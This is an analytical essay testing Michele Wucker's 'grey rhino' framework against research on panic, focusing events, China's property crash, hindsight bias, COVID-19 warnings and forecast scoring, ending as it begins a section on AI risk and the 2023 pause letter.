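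Clarke concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters. He relies on case studies and on the experience of researchers such as Quarantelli, who told him that nearly 700 field studies had found only a very few marginal instances of panic. *Facilitating Collective Psychosocial Resilience in the Public in Emergencies* (Drury, Carter and colleagues, 2019) also concludes that panic is rare, but notes that people in some evacuations act selfishly and without coordination, and that about 15 percent of people freeze. It adds that behaviour is often labelled "panic" afterwards when it may have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

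None of this research directly tests Wucker's claim, because people in a burning building face different decisions from officials considering a bank rescue or a border policy. *Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) is closer to her subject. Drawing on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, Clarke and Chess argue that people in authority can fear panic, cause it and panic themselves. They call their argument "evocative, not definitive", and their examples can't establish how often officials overreact, though writers sometimes cite "elite panic" as if officials were known to panic more often than the public.

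There is better evidence that officials wrongly expect the public to panic. According to Clarke, the owners of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant played down the danger during the 1979 accident to limit panic. Drury and colleagues cite research in which people became more anxious when they thought authorities weren't telling them enough. Withholding a warning about a grey rhino does even more harm, because it makes the threat less visible.

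*The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reviews 21 studies of how such beliefs affect police, firefighters and other emergency workers. Fourteen of them dealt with the belief that the public will panic. It concludes that responders who expect disorder centralise control, restrict information and divert resources from saving lives. That is plausible, but 13 of the 21 studies were theoretical, and only one compared the preferred tactics of people who believed the myths with those of people who didn't.

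"Panic" has other meanings that fit Wucker's examples better. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) lists five uses of the word, including moral panics, in which part of the public demands protection from a group it sees as dangerous. Wucker's border example is closer to a moral panic than to a stampede. Aguirre also mentions crowds outside banks, though Quarantelli deliberately excludes financial panics.

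A bank run can do great damage without anyone acting irrationally. Suppose a bank owes 100 savers 1,000 dollars each. Its loans are worth 100,000 dollars if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only 70,000 if it must sell them today. If the savers wait, the bank can pay all of them. If everyone demands their money at once, the first 70 get all of it and the last 30 get nothing. So a saver who expects the others to run has a good reason to run first.

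Wucker's fourth stage makes most sense if "panic" means either a run of this kind or a decision that leaders make with too little time. There is little evidence that a terrified public rushes into mistakes.

### When a shock changes policy

Wucker also claims that urgency makes action more likely. Political scientists have studied this as "focusing events", a term John Kingdon introduced in 1984. He thought policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that has people's attention, a worked-out proposal, and favourable politics. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that a crisis mainly supplies the attention. If nobody has a proposal ready, or politicians oppose the change, the crisis can pass without one. So diagnosis can be useful even before anyone is willing to act on it, because the remedy will be ready when a shock comes.

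Thomas Birkland, who worked on that study, defined the idea more strictly in 1997. His focusing events are sudden, rare and harmful, they affect a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of them at almost the same time. For example, the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States also attract enormous attention but seldom change policy. Rival groups use the attention to promote their own explanations and remedies, so each shooting restarts the argument over the diagnosis.

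DeLeo and colleagues also report that an event has more influence on policy when people can claim it was unforeseeable, since this lets officials blame chance instead of themselves. That is awkward for Wucker, who wants to hold people responsible for ignoring warnings. Officials may find it easier to support a reform if they don't have to admit that they should have passed it earlier.

Many grey rhinos don't arrive the way Birkland describes. COVID-19 developed over weeks, spread everywhere, and didn't surprise the experts. DeLeo and colleagues found that the pandemic dominated the news and Congress's agenda, but when they wrote, it had not led to lessons that governments could apply to similar threats. They warn that a new law doesn't prove anyone has learned anything, because it may simply give more money to the same institutions.

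*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries over eight years and found that those with more frequent or more severe natural hazards generally did not improve their policies for reducing disaster risk more than the others did. This held after the researchers allowed for income, the type of hazard and the quality of the policies at the start. Because the result is an average, some disasters may still have led to reforms like the Oil Pollution Act, but it is evidence against a general rule that people act once a disaster has hurt them.

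### China's property debt

Chinese officials named property as a grey rhino four years before the crash and restricted borrowing a year before it. By 28 July 2017, a senior official had called for effective measures against the property bubble and the other grey rhinos on the official list (China Daily, 2017). Wucker heard similar worries in China that summer. She told the Carnegie Council that a property crash was especially serious because it could set off other crises.

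The government was already trying to reduce debt, but mostly outside property development. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, a campaign launched in 2016 halved credit growth by restricting informal lending. Property developers kept borrowing throughout. Bruegel's *China real estate developers* (2020) noted that the campaign had partly controlled the debts of state-owned companies but not those of private ones, and it cited an estimate that Chinese developers' leverage was four times higher than the global level. It called the developers' finances probably the most obvious grey rhino in the Chinese economy, apart from the trade war, and suggested that investors had overlooked the risk.

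Developers typically sold flats before building them and used the buyers' money, along with loans, to buy more land. Yicai Global's *Property Developers’ Debt* explains that rising land prices forced them to raise ever more money. There were nearly 100,000 developers, but the three largest had almost tripled their share of sales in ten years, so the failure of one of them would do more damage than before.

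In August 2020, and again later that year, Guo Shuqing, the head of China's banking and insurance regulator, called property the biggest threat to the country's financial stability. Caixin's *Real Estate Is Biggest ‘Gray Rhino’ Threat to China’s Financial System* (2020) quotes his figure that property accounted for 39 percent of all bank loans. Frank Tang of the South China Morning Post quotes him as saying that more than 100 of the 130 financial crises since the start of the twentieth century were related to property.

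The second figure means that about three quarters of financial crises involved property. It can't be used to forecast China's risk, because that would require knowing what share of property booms ended in a crisis, and Guo's count leaves out the booms that ended quietly.

That August, regulators also told a group of large developers about new borrowing limits, which became known as the "three red lines". A developer's liabilities, not counting advance payments from buyers, could be no more than 70 percent of its assets. Its net debt could not exceed its equity, and it needed enough cash to cover its short-term debt. A developer that met all three conditions could increase its debt by up to 15 percent a year, while one that failed all three could not increase it.

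Evergrande, one of the largest developers, failed all three. It owed about 2 trillion yuan, or 300 billion dollars, including debts to suppliers and to buyers waiting for their flats. It missed interest payments in September 2021, and the rating agency Fitch declared it in default that December. Country Garden, another large developer, defaulted in 2023. A Hong Kong court ordered Evergrande's liquidation in January 2024. In November 2025 even Vanke, whose largest shareholder belongs to the city of Shenzhen, asked bondholders for more time to pay.

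The slump was still going on at the start of 2026. According to China's statistics bureau, sales of new property were about 8.4 trillion yuan in 2025, down 54 percent from 18.2 trillion in 2021. Guo had said he was worried about the stability of the financial system, but no large Chinese bank had failed.

There is a good case that the limits set off the crash. Developers had depended on new loans to finish old projects. Once lenders and buyers saw that the weakest firms could not borrow more, they had reason to fear that those firms would never finish their flats. Buyers held back, sales fell, and healthier developers also ran short of money. This was much like the run on the bank, because paying for an unbuilt flat was safe only if enough other people kept paying for theirs.

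But the limits didn't create the debt. Rhodium Group describes the bubble as unprecedented and still growing until it burst in late 2021. The new rules allowed debt to increase by at most 15 percent a year, and at that rate it grows by half in three years. Postponing the limits from 2020 to 2023 could therefore have made the eventual losses much larger. Households would also have been more exposed, because their wealth increasingly depended on property, as the European Central Bank observed in 2022. By the same reasoning, limits introduced gradually from 2017 would probably have done less harm than those of 2020.

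The limits probably made the crash earlier and more abrupt, and a later crash would probably have been worse, though this is a judgement and not a finding. The government's clearer mistake was failing to protect buyers. It did not announce special loans to finish stalled projects until the summer of 2022, after buyers at hundreds of sites had threatened to stop paying their mortgages. Officials had correctly identified dangerous borrowing but had not prepared for what would happen when it stopped.

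The order of events also fits poorly with Wucker's sequence. Regulators acted first, and buyers and lenders panicked afterwards, partly because of what the regulators had done.

### The comparison with grief

A few exceptions wouldn't matter much if there were strong evidence that people normally go through the five stages in order. Wucker compares her stages with Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's, so research on grief is a natural place to look for it. Kübler-Ross described denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance in *On Death and Dying* (1969), based on interviews with dying patients. She did not test the order statistically. Others later applied the stages to the bereaved.

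The best-known test is *An Empirical Examination of the Stage Theory of Grief* (2007), by Paul Maciejewski and colleagues. They asked 233 bereaved people in Connecticut about a slightly different version of the stages (disbelief, yearning, anger, depression and acceptance) during the two years after a death. Acceptance, rather than disbelief, was the most common response even in the first months, and yearning was the strongest negative feeling throughout.

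The results also gave the theory some support. When the researchers put the feelings on a common scale, the peaks came in the order the theory predicts: disbelief in the first month, yearning in the fourth, anger in the fifth and depression in the sixth, while acceptance kept rising.

But an average for a group doesn't show that any individual went through the stages. Suppose a third of mourners feel only yearning, which peaks in the fourth month. Another third feel only anger, which peaks in the fifth, and the rest feel only depression, which peaks in the sixth. The group's averages would peak in the predicted order even though nobody had gone through more than one stage. A 2002 study by George Bonanno and colleagues suggests that individuals differ a great deal. The researchers followed 205 people from before a spouse's death until 18 months afterwards, and nearly half had little depression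 at any point.

This doesn't refute Wucker's model, because a government facing a debt crisis isn't in mourning and her stages differ from Kübler-Ross's after the first one. But it means the comparison with grief can't serve as evidence for her sequence, and she offers little other evidence. Larsson fairly complains that she never strongly motivates the framework.

### Could the stages be wrong?

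Wucker describes the stages so flexibly that it is hard to say what would count against them. She put the refugee crisis in three stages at once and wrote that climate change spanned all five. She says responses reach action only "if we are lucky", and sometimes only after the damage. A threat could be in any of 31 combinations of the five stages. If the model allows all of them, in any order, no observation could contradict it.

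The model becomes more definite when applied to one party at a time, such as the lenders in a debt crisis. Researchers could choose a set of current threats, write rules for assigning each party to a stage, perhaps based on budgets, published plans and public statements, and check once a year. If the model is right, a party that changes stage should move to the next one on the list. A random guess among the other four stages would be right 25 percent of the time, so the model would have to do clearly better. To be useful for forecasting the following year, it would also have to beat the simple guess that nothing will change.

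Researchers would need to choose the threats before knowing how they turned out. A writer who looks back at famous crises will mostly find threats that ended in disaster or rescue, because people remember those. Threats that worried people for a few years and then dropped out of the news are less likely to appear in a book.

The economist Anthony Downs described this outcome in *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay on Americans' concern for the environment. He argued that public interest in many problems follows an "issue-attention cycle". The table compares this cycle with Wucker's stages.

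| Order | Wucker | Downs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Denial | The problem exists, but the public pays little attention |
| 2 | Muddling | People discover it with alarm and are eager to solve it |
| 3 | Diagnosis | They realise how much a solution would cost |
| 4 | Panic | They gradually lose interest |
| 5 | Action | Another issue takes its place, often with the problem unsolved |

Alarm comes late in Wucker's sequence and leads to action, but it comes early in Downs's and fades. If Wucker is right, growing alarm means that action may be near, but if Downs is right, supporters of a remedy have a limited time to use public concern before people find out what the remedy costs.

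Downs expected the cycle only for problems that most people don't suffer from themselves, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that aren't exciting enough to hold attention. China's property crash fits these conditions poorly, because millions of households had their savings in property, and people paying for unfinished flats won't lose interest in the problem.

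Some effects of a shock can last after attention fades. DeLeo and colleagues point out that Birkland, unlike Downs, found that a shock can produce lasting changes in institutions. The Oil Pollution Act stayed in force long after news coverage of the Exxon Valdez spill had faded. Downs also acknowledged that agencies and programmes set up during a period of alarm often outlive it. He and Wucker can both find cases that fit their sequences, which is a reason not to treat either sequence as a forecast.

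### Describing where each party stands

The stages are more useful as descriptions. In China in autumn 2021, regulators had reached the action stage by restricting borrowing. Evergrande was muddling, selling flats at a discount and paying suppliers late while it put off a full restructuring of its debts. Many buyers were panicking because their flats might never be built.

These labels help explain why no single policy could have worked for everyone. Another warning about excessive debt would not have helped the buyers, who needed a credible promise that somebody would finish their homes. Evergrande's managers also knew about the debt already, but they lacked a reason to deal with their creditors before the money ran out.

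Nobody in 2017 could have used the same labels to predict when the government would act, or that a run would follow. That would have required knowing how much cash developers had, when their loans were due, how many flats they had sold but not built, and how much political pain the government was willing to accept.

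## Whether a grey rhino can be recognised before it does damage

Chinese officials identified the danger in property four years before the crash, but writers on grey rhinos usually start with a disaster and look for people who warned of it. They nearly always find some. The main objection to the idea is that if ignored warnings can be found before almost any disaster, calling something a grey rhino may mean little more than that it happened.

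People looking back tend to overestimate how much anyone could have known, and they forget the similar warnings that came to nothing.

### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account stopped before the end and listed four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

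Fischhoff divided the students at random into five groups. One group did not learn how the war ended. Each of the other four read an extra sentence saying that a different one of the outcomes had happened, so three of these groups read a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

In one version of the experiment, students who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, and those who believed the British had won gave it 57 percent. A Gurkha victory got 21 percent from students who didn't know the ending and 38 percent from those who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 of these comparisons across four events, and the estimate was higher in every one when students believed the outcome had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

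Some of that rise could be reasonable, because an outcome is itself evidence. A reader who learns that the Gurkhas won may rightly conclude that fighting in the mountains mattered more than it seemed to. So Fischhoff told other students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. When he asked students to guess the answers of people who hadn't been told the outcome, their guesses were 8.7 points too high. People make the same kind of guess when they decide what a minister should have foreseen.

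The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One fact in the passage was that British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won rated this the most relevant of the twelve facts, at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, had described the same effect in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941, yet the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised the fleet. Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that pointed to the attack, from noise, the much larger number of clues that pointed elsewhere or meant nothing. Some of the evidence suggested that Japan would attack South-East Asia or the Soviet Union. After the event, she wrote, "a signal is always crystal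 clear", because everybody knows which disaster it pointed to. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his research, Fischhoff credits her with showing how the bias led people to blame the fleet's commander, Admiral Kimmel, for missing signals among the noise.

Attempts to replicate the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful replication from 2021 with 890 participants and an average effect of 0.6 standard deviations. It also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025, both by researchers who were also studying depressive symptoms.

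Evidence from a real crisis supports Fischhoff's finding. For *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government* (2022), Herz, Kistler and colleagues asked Americans on 15 March 2020, when the United States had 68 confirmed deaths from COVID-19, which restrictions they wanted. A month later, with more than 28,000 dead, they asked the same people to recall their answers and paid them 25 cents for each correct one. On average, people remembered wanting significantly stricter measures than they had chosen in March. The researchers also asked a random half to say, before recalling their answers, what the government should have done. That half misremembered more, and their trust in the government fell further.

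An event can still look unforeseeable in hindsight, though. In Giroux, Derksen and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias and COVID-19*, Canadians and Americans also misremembered their earlier judgements about the pandemic, yet they rated it as unforeseeable. The bias can even double an event's estimated probability and still leave it looking unlikely. In Fischhoff's experiment, the estimate for the least expected ending rose from 6 percent to 12 percent among students who believed it had happened. Hindsight bias is therefore a better reason to doubt claims that a disaster was "obvious" than to doubt that anyone could have imagined it.

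### The warnings that came to nothing

Someone who studies only disasters can overestimate how well warnings predict them, even with a perfect memory. Suppose there were 1,000 threats people could have worried about twenty years ago, and ten have since struck. Nine of those ten had loud warnings, but so did 100 of the others.

| | Struck | Never struck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loud warnings | 9 | 100 | 109 |
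| No loud warnings | 1 | 890 | 891 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Experts warned of 90 percent of the ten disasters, so a writer who studies those disasters may conclude that leaders ignore the obvious. An official who received all 109 warnings in advance would have seen about 8 percent of them come true. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps anyone decide what to do about the next warning.

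The warnings in this example are still valuable. A threat with a loud warning is more than 70 times as likely to strike as one without. If each disaster costs 100 and each remedy costs 5, dealing with all 109 threats costs 545 and prevents 900 of damage. An official could sensibly act on every warning even if she expects eleven out of twelve to be false. If each remedy costs 10, acting on them all costs 1,090, which is more than the damage prevented.

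She would then need a way to sort the warnings. If checking the evidence removes 80 of the 100 false alarms but also two of the nine true warnings, 27 warnings remain, and seven of them, or 26 percent, come true. Dealing with all 27 at 10 each costs 270 and prevents 700 of damage.

These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones, because nobody keeps a full register of warnings that came to nothing.

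### Whether COVID-19 was a grey rhino

COVID-19 is a good test because we can check when the warnings about a pandemic were published. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, published *A World at Risk* on 18 September 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases. The report described "a very real threat" that a fast-moving respiratory disease would kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5 percent of the world economy, according to The Independent's *World facing ‘acute risk of devastating disease pandemics’ which would kill millions*.

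After the 2009 influenza pandemic and the West African Ebola epidemic, expert panels told governments what to fix. The chairs of the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board wrote that governments had carried out many of these recommendations poorly or not at all. They described a "cycle of panic and neglect" in which countries act during an outbreak and forget about it afterwards.

Governments had included pandemics in their plans. Britain's 2017 National Risk Register gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths for an influenza pandemic. Some experts had rehearsed a pandemic like COVID-19. On 18 October 2019, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum ran Event 201, an exercise in New York in which an imaginary coronavirus spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million.

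In "No, the coronavirus pandemic wasn't an 'unforeseen problem'", published in the Washington Post on 17 March 2020, Michele Wucker repeated her complaint that the black swan label gives policymakers an excuse for failing to act. Taleb also rejected the label, calling the pandemic a white swan, meaning a near-certainty. He recalled that *The Black Swan* had warned of a virus spreading across the planet.

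Wucker published her article six days after the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic, so it is an argument about responsibility rather than a forecast. What people wrote in 2019 and earlier is better evidence for her side.

Some of that evidence is much less favourable to her. For the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020*, published in January 2020, more than 700 business leaders, officials, academics and others scored 30 global risks from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact over the next ten years. Infectious disease came tenth by impact and did not make the top ten by likelihood, where extreme weather came first. Respondents also considered whether 40 current problems would get worse during 2020. The list included heat waves, trade disputes and the criminal use of cryptocurrencies, but no epidemic. The survey was still open when the Forum helped to run the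 pandemic exercise Event 201.

The Forum itself took the danger more seriously than the people it surveyed did. The World Economic Forum's *Going Viral* (2019), a chapter of that year's report, warned that changes in how people live had increased the risk of a devastating outbreak. *False Positive* (2020), a chapter on health systems in the next edition, reported that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. GARP's *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* says that pandemics ranked among the top five risks by impact in 2007 and 2008, though lower by likelihood.

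To professional risk watchers, a pandemic was therefore a visible and large threat, but not an especially probable one. After one arrived, infectious disease rose to first place by impact in the Forum's next report (Down To Earth, *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*, 2021) and to fourth by likelihood (*Contagious diseases, climate change 'key global risks'*). In a separate survey of business leaders during the first half of 2020, it rose 28 places to second (*Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey*). Anyone who identifies grey rhinos by counting mentions on such lists, as Wucker did in 2016, will tend to find the threats that people have experienced most recently.

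### A pandemic some day, or this virus this year

Much of the disagreement over whether a threat is probable disappears once the claim specifies a time period. Madhav and colleagues estimate that a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 is more likely than not within fifty years, but that the chance of one starting in any given year is only 2 to 3 percent. Given those odds, someone who bet in the summer of 2019 that there would be no such pandemic in 2020 made a sensible bet, even though they lost.

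In March 2020, the economist Jeffrey Frankel made this distinction in *Foreseeable Unforeseeables*, published by Project Syndicate. He argued that experts knew a pandemic was likely eventually and would be severe, but not when it would come or exactly what it would be. He thinks political systems ignore a risk that sounds as small as 5 percent a year. At that rate, the event has a 40 percent chance of happening within a decade.

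The threat that governments neglected was a severe respiratory pandemic at some point in the coming decades, though no one in 2019 could have named the virus itself. That threat was a grey rhino if one accepts a horizon of fifty years. The label is harder to defend over ten years, when such a pandemic was about three or four times more likely not to happen than to happen. Even over ten years, governments may still have been wrong to neglect the threat, because the expected loss was enormous and some of the precautions were cheap.

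This particular virus became a charging rhino early in 2020. On 26 January, when China had reported about 2,000 cases, Taleb, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam published a note urging governments to restrict travel at once. They named the threat and a remedy while most of the world still had time to act. Their note was a far more impressive warning than a general prediction of plagues, although it too gave no probability.

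Britain's experience suggests that governments needed to know a little more than the fact that some pandemic was coming. The 2017 risk register listed new infectious diseases separately from influenza and gave an estimate of up to 100 deaths for an outbreak of one. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain, which was well within the register's range for influenza but about 2,000 times its figure for a new disease.

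Baroness Hallett, a former judge, examined these preparations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* of July 2024. According to VaccineNation's summary, she found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The blog post *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (plawiuk, 2024) quotes her finding that the coronavirus outbreaks of SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving one out of the risk assessments was "a fundamental error". Officials had not rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

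Other countries had similar gaps. Rietveld, Hobson and colleagues (2024) found in *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* that pandemic exercises had mostly dealt with influenza and that some European plans advised against wearing masks and closing borders. The Netherlands held an influenza exercise in 2019 that concentrated on communication and coordination between managers, and some participants later said it was nothing like the real pandemic.

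Hallett's finding deserves some of the caution that Fischhoff recommends. SARS and MERS look like signals now, but in 2019 they could also have reassured people, because each had killed fewer than 1,000 people worldwide and health workers had contained SARS within months. There had also been false alarms. In 2005 a senior United Nations official warned that bird flu might kill as many as 150 million people, which did not happen. Critics accused the World Health Organization of exaggerating the 2009 influenza pandemic, which was milder than many had feared.

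Still, her criticism holds up better than most because it doesn't depend on knowing that a coronavirus would come next. Planners knew that a new disease might spread before people had symptoms, or that an effective vaccine might take a long time. Officials could have tested measures such as contact tracing, which would help against many such diseases, without choosing a particular virus.

### Wucker's list ten years later

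In a Carnegie Council talk dated 22 June 2016, Wucker named her five leading policy rhinos: the fragmentation of the European Union, liquidity shocks in financial markets (sudden shortages of cash or of buyers), political instability in the United States, climate change and the Middle East. The list is close to a set of predictions, but she gave no dates or probabilities, so its accuracy depends on how each entry is interpreted.

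| Entry | A reading that came true | A reading that had not come true by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Britain voted to leave on 23 June 2016 and left in January 2020 | A second member leaves, or a country gives up the euro |
| Market liquidity | Investors rushed for cash in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to support even the market in US government bonds | A financial crisis causes a global recession, as in 2008 |
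| United States | A crowd stormed the Capitol in January 2021 to stop Congress confirming an election result | One of the two main parties breaks up |
| Climate change | 2024 was the hottest year on record | Long-term warming reaches 2°C |
| Middle East | War began in Gaza in October 2023, and Syria's government fell in December 2024 | The Egyptian or Saudi government collapses |

Wucker gets five out of five in the middle column and none in the right-hand one, and neither score is fair. She deserves at least partial credit for her warning about the European Union, because she mentioned Brexit explicitly and Britain's departure was a serious loss to the Union. But she also described a danger that the Union would break up, and it has not. The threats in the other four entries have all caused real trouble.

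That isn't much evidence of foresight, because all five problems were already under way in 2016. Someone who predicted that the worst problems in the news would continue would have done about as well. An undated prediction of conflict in the Middle East is especially likely to come true.

On liquidity, Wucker pointed to low interest rates, speculative bubbles, oil prices and China's debt, but told a questioner that she had no idea what in particular would set off the next crisis. The pandemic, which caused the panic of March 2020, was not on her list. Neither was a full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine, which began less than six years later. Five entries could not reasonably be expected to cover everything, and Wucker offered them as priorities, not forecasts, so the list is of limited use as evidence that people can recognise grey rhinos in advance.

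She did mention the investor Byron Wien, whose claims could be scored. Each January he published ten "surprises" for the coming year. He gave each one at least an even chance, although the market did not. If his odds were right, at least five should have come true in an average year, and anyone could count them in December.

### When people act and nothing happens

When people have dealt with a threat, there is even less evidence for judging whether the warning was right. Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. Programmers had warned about this for decades, and the date of the problem was certain. Companies and governments spent an estimated 300 to 600 billion dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

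Some people took the quiet New Year as proof that the repairs had worked, and others as proof that the danger had been a myth, but it could not show which was right. Suppose someone thought the bug was equally likely to be harmless or to cause a catastrophe if left unrepaired, and expected repairs to prevent a catastrophe 95 percent of the time. The chance of a quiet New Year would be 95 percent if the bug was dangerous and 100 percent if it was harmless. After seeing one, that person should lower the chance that the bug was dangerous from 50 percent to about 49.

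Comparing places that did different amounts of work is more informative. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States or Britain, but they also had few serious failures. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the spending was unnecessary. But countries that started late could use corrected software and lessons from those that started early, and some depended less on old computer systems.

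Engineers had a better test, because they could set a computer's clock forward and see whether its programs failed, and many did. The bug also caused a few real mistakes. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. The threat was probably real for some important systems, but people probably also paid for a good deal of checking they didn't need.

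In other cases we can be more confident that an alarm was false. After a soldier died of a new strain of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in February 1976, the American government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but the vaccine wasn't the reason, because the strain died out without spreading widely, even in countries that vaccinated nobody. The vaccine also gave a small number of people a paralysing nerve disease.

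Even that doesn't prove the government was wrong to prepare. In the 1,000-threat example, an official who buys cheap remedies for all 109 threats will usually be preparing for something that never comes. A fair judgement depends on whether the odds, the price and the likely damage justified the decision at the time. The officials of 1976 are easier to criticise for vaccinating people before the virus had spread than for making the vaccine, which they could have stored.

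### Judging the person who warns

Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, and R. P. Eddy, a former American diplomat, proposed a way to sort warnings in *Warnings: Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (2017). In Greek myth, Cassandra could foresee the future, but nobody believed her. Clarke himself had warned about al-Qaeda before September 2001.

Their method, the "Cassandra coefficient", uses some two dozen features in four groups. One group concerns the warning, such as whether people doubt it because nothing like the predicted event has happened before. Another concerns the decision-makers, who may each think somebody else is responsible. A third concerns the person giving the warning, who should be a proven expert, reason from data and feel a personal duty to speak. The last concerns the critics, and it is a sign of trouble if they lack expertise, have a professional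 stake in the old view, or say only that now is not the time.

These questions are reasonable, but Clarke and Eddy found the features by looking at cases in which a correct warning was ignored, such as Hurricane Katrina and Bernard Madoff's investment fraud. This repeats the selection error. If nearly all people who give correct warnings are anxious, expert and full of data, these traits help to identify them only if people who raise false alarms are less likely to have them. Paul Ehrlich, a respected biologist with plenty of data, wrongly predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade.

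The method also mixes up whether a warning is true with why officials might ignore it. The evidence and the warner's record bear on whether it is true. Diffuse responsibility only helps explain why officials might ignore it, since they can be just as disorganised when a warning is false. Counting poor objections in the warner's favour is also risky, because people make poor objections to false warnings too.

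Nobody appears to have published a proper test of the method, but the second half of the book offers a small one. In it, Clarke and Eddy applied their ideas to seven living people with unproven warnings. One was the journalist Laurie Garrett, who had been warning about pandemics since the 1990s, and COVID-19 arrived less than three years after the book came out. That is a success, but many people were worried about pandemics in 2017 without using the method. Most of the other warnings, including those about an asteroid strike and a nuclear winter, concern events that may not happen for decades, if ever.

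Researchers could test whether grey rhinos can be recognised in advance by collecting every prominent warning from, say, 2005, including those people have since forgotten, and asking raters to score them from documents of that year. The raters would know how the famous cases ended, so hindsight bias could influence their scores. Fischhoff avoided this problem by choosing events obscure enough that his students didn't know the outcome. A test of warnings could likewise use local or technical threats. The method would be useful if the highest-scoring warnings came true much more often than the rest.

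### What a claim about the future needs

Anyone who calls something a grey rhino should specify an event clearly enough for a stranger to judge whether it has happened, the probability that it will happen by a given date, and a remedy that somebody could use but isn't using.

For example, someone might claim that there is a 20 percent chance that, before the end of 2036, a new respiratory virus will kill at least 15 million people within two years. They might add that governments could substantially reduce the deaths by keeping vaccine factories ready for an unfamiliar virus, and state the annual cost, which governments are not paying. The 2019 report by the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board named a lethal respiratory pandemic and listed urgent actions, but its warning did not indicate how likely such a pandemic was by any date.

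Events can't prove a single probability forecast wrong unless it gave a probability of zero or 100 percent. For example, Fischhoff points out that nobody can refute a claim that there was a 7 percent chance of nuclear war during the 1960s. But a forecaster who gives 20 percent to each of 50 separate threats should see about ten happen, and if thirty do, something is wrong with the forecasts.

The usual measure is the Brier score, which for each forecast is

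score = (p − o)^2

where *p* is the probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If ten of the 50 threats strike, a forecaster who gave each one 20 percent gets an average of 0.16. An alarmist who gave each one 90 percent gets 0.65, and somebody who dismissed them all with a probability of zero gets 0.20.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to judge a forecast. The person who dismissed every threat scored nearly as well as the good forecaster, and far better than the alarmist. With rarer threats, the gap between the first two almost vanishes. If only 2 percent of threats strike, a forecaster who gives the right odds scores 0.0196 and one who always says "never" scores 0.02. But a government that believed the second forecaster would prepare for nothing. Forecasts also have to be judged by the decisions they support, which means comparing the damage with the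 price of the remedy.

The US Geological Survey's forecast for a magnitude 9 Cascadia earthquake meets most of these requirements, since it gives an event, a period and a probability. To accuse a city of neglecting the threat, a resident would still need to identify the schools likely to collapse, find out what strengthening them would cost, and show that the city could afford the work and has not done it.

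## Whether an AI catastrophe is probable and visible enough to count

Wucker found artificial intelligence hard to classify, and in 2017 she used it as her example of an unidentified rhino. She told Jaye that some people thought robots would never do much, while others thought they would take jobs but create many more. She was certain only of "huge disruptions to the job markets", and expected their nature to stay unclear for some time. She did not mention extinction or loss of control. That was five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and she doesn't appear to have published a new classification since.

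A grey rhino is a specific event, but people use "AI risk" to mean at least four dangers: mass job losses, attacks carried out with AI, a perhaps permanent loss of human control over AI systems, and human extinction. Someone can think job losses nearly certain and extinction nearly impossible, so each danger should be assessed separately.

### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. It called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and described a race to build systems that even their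 makers could not understand or reliably control.

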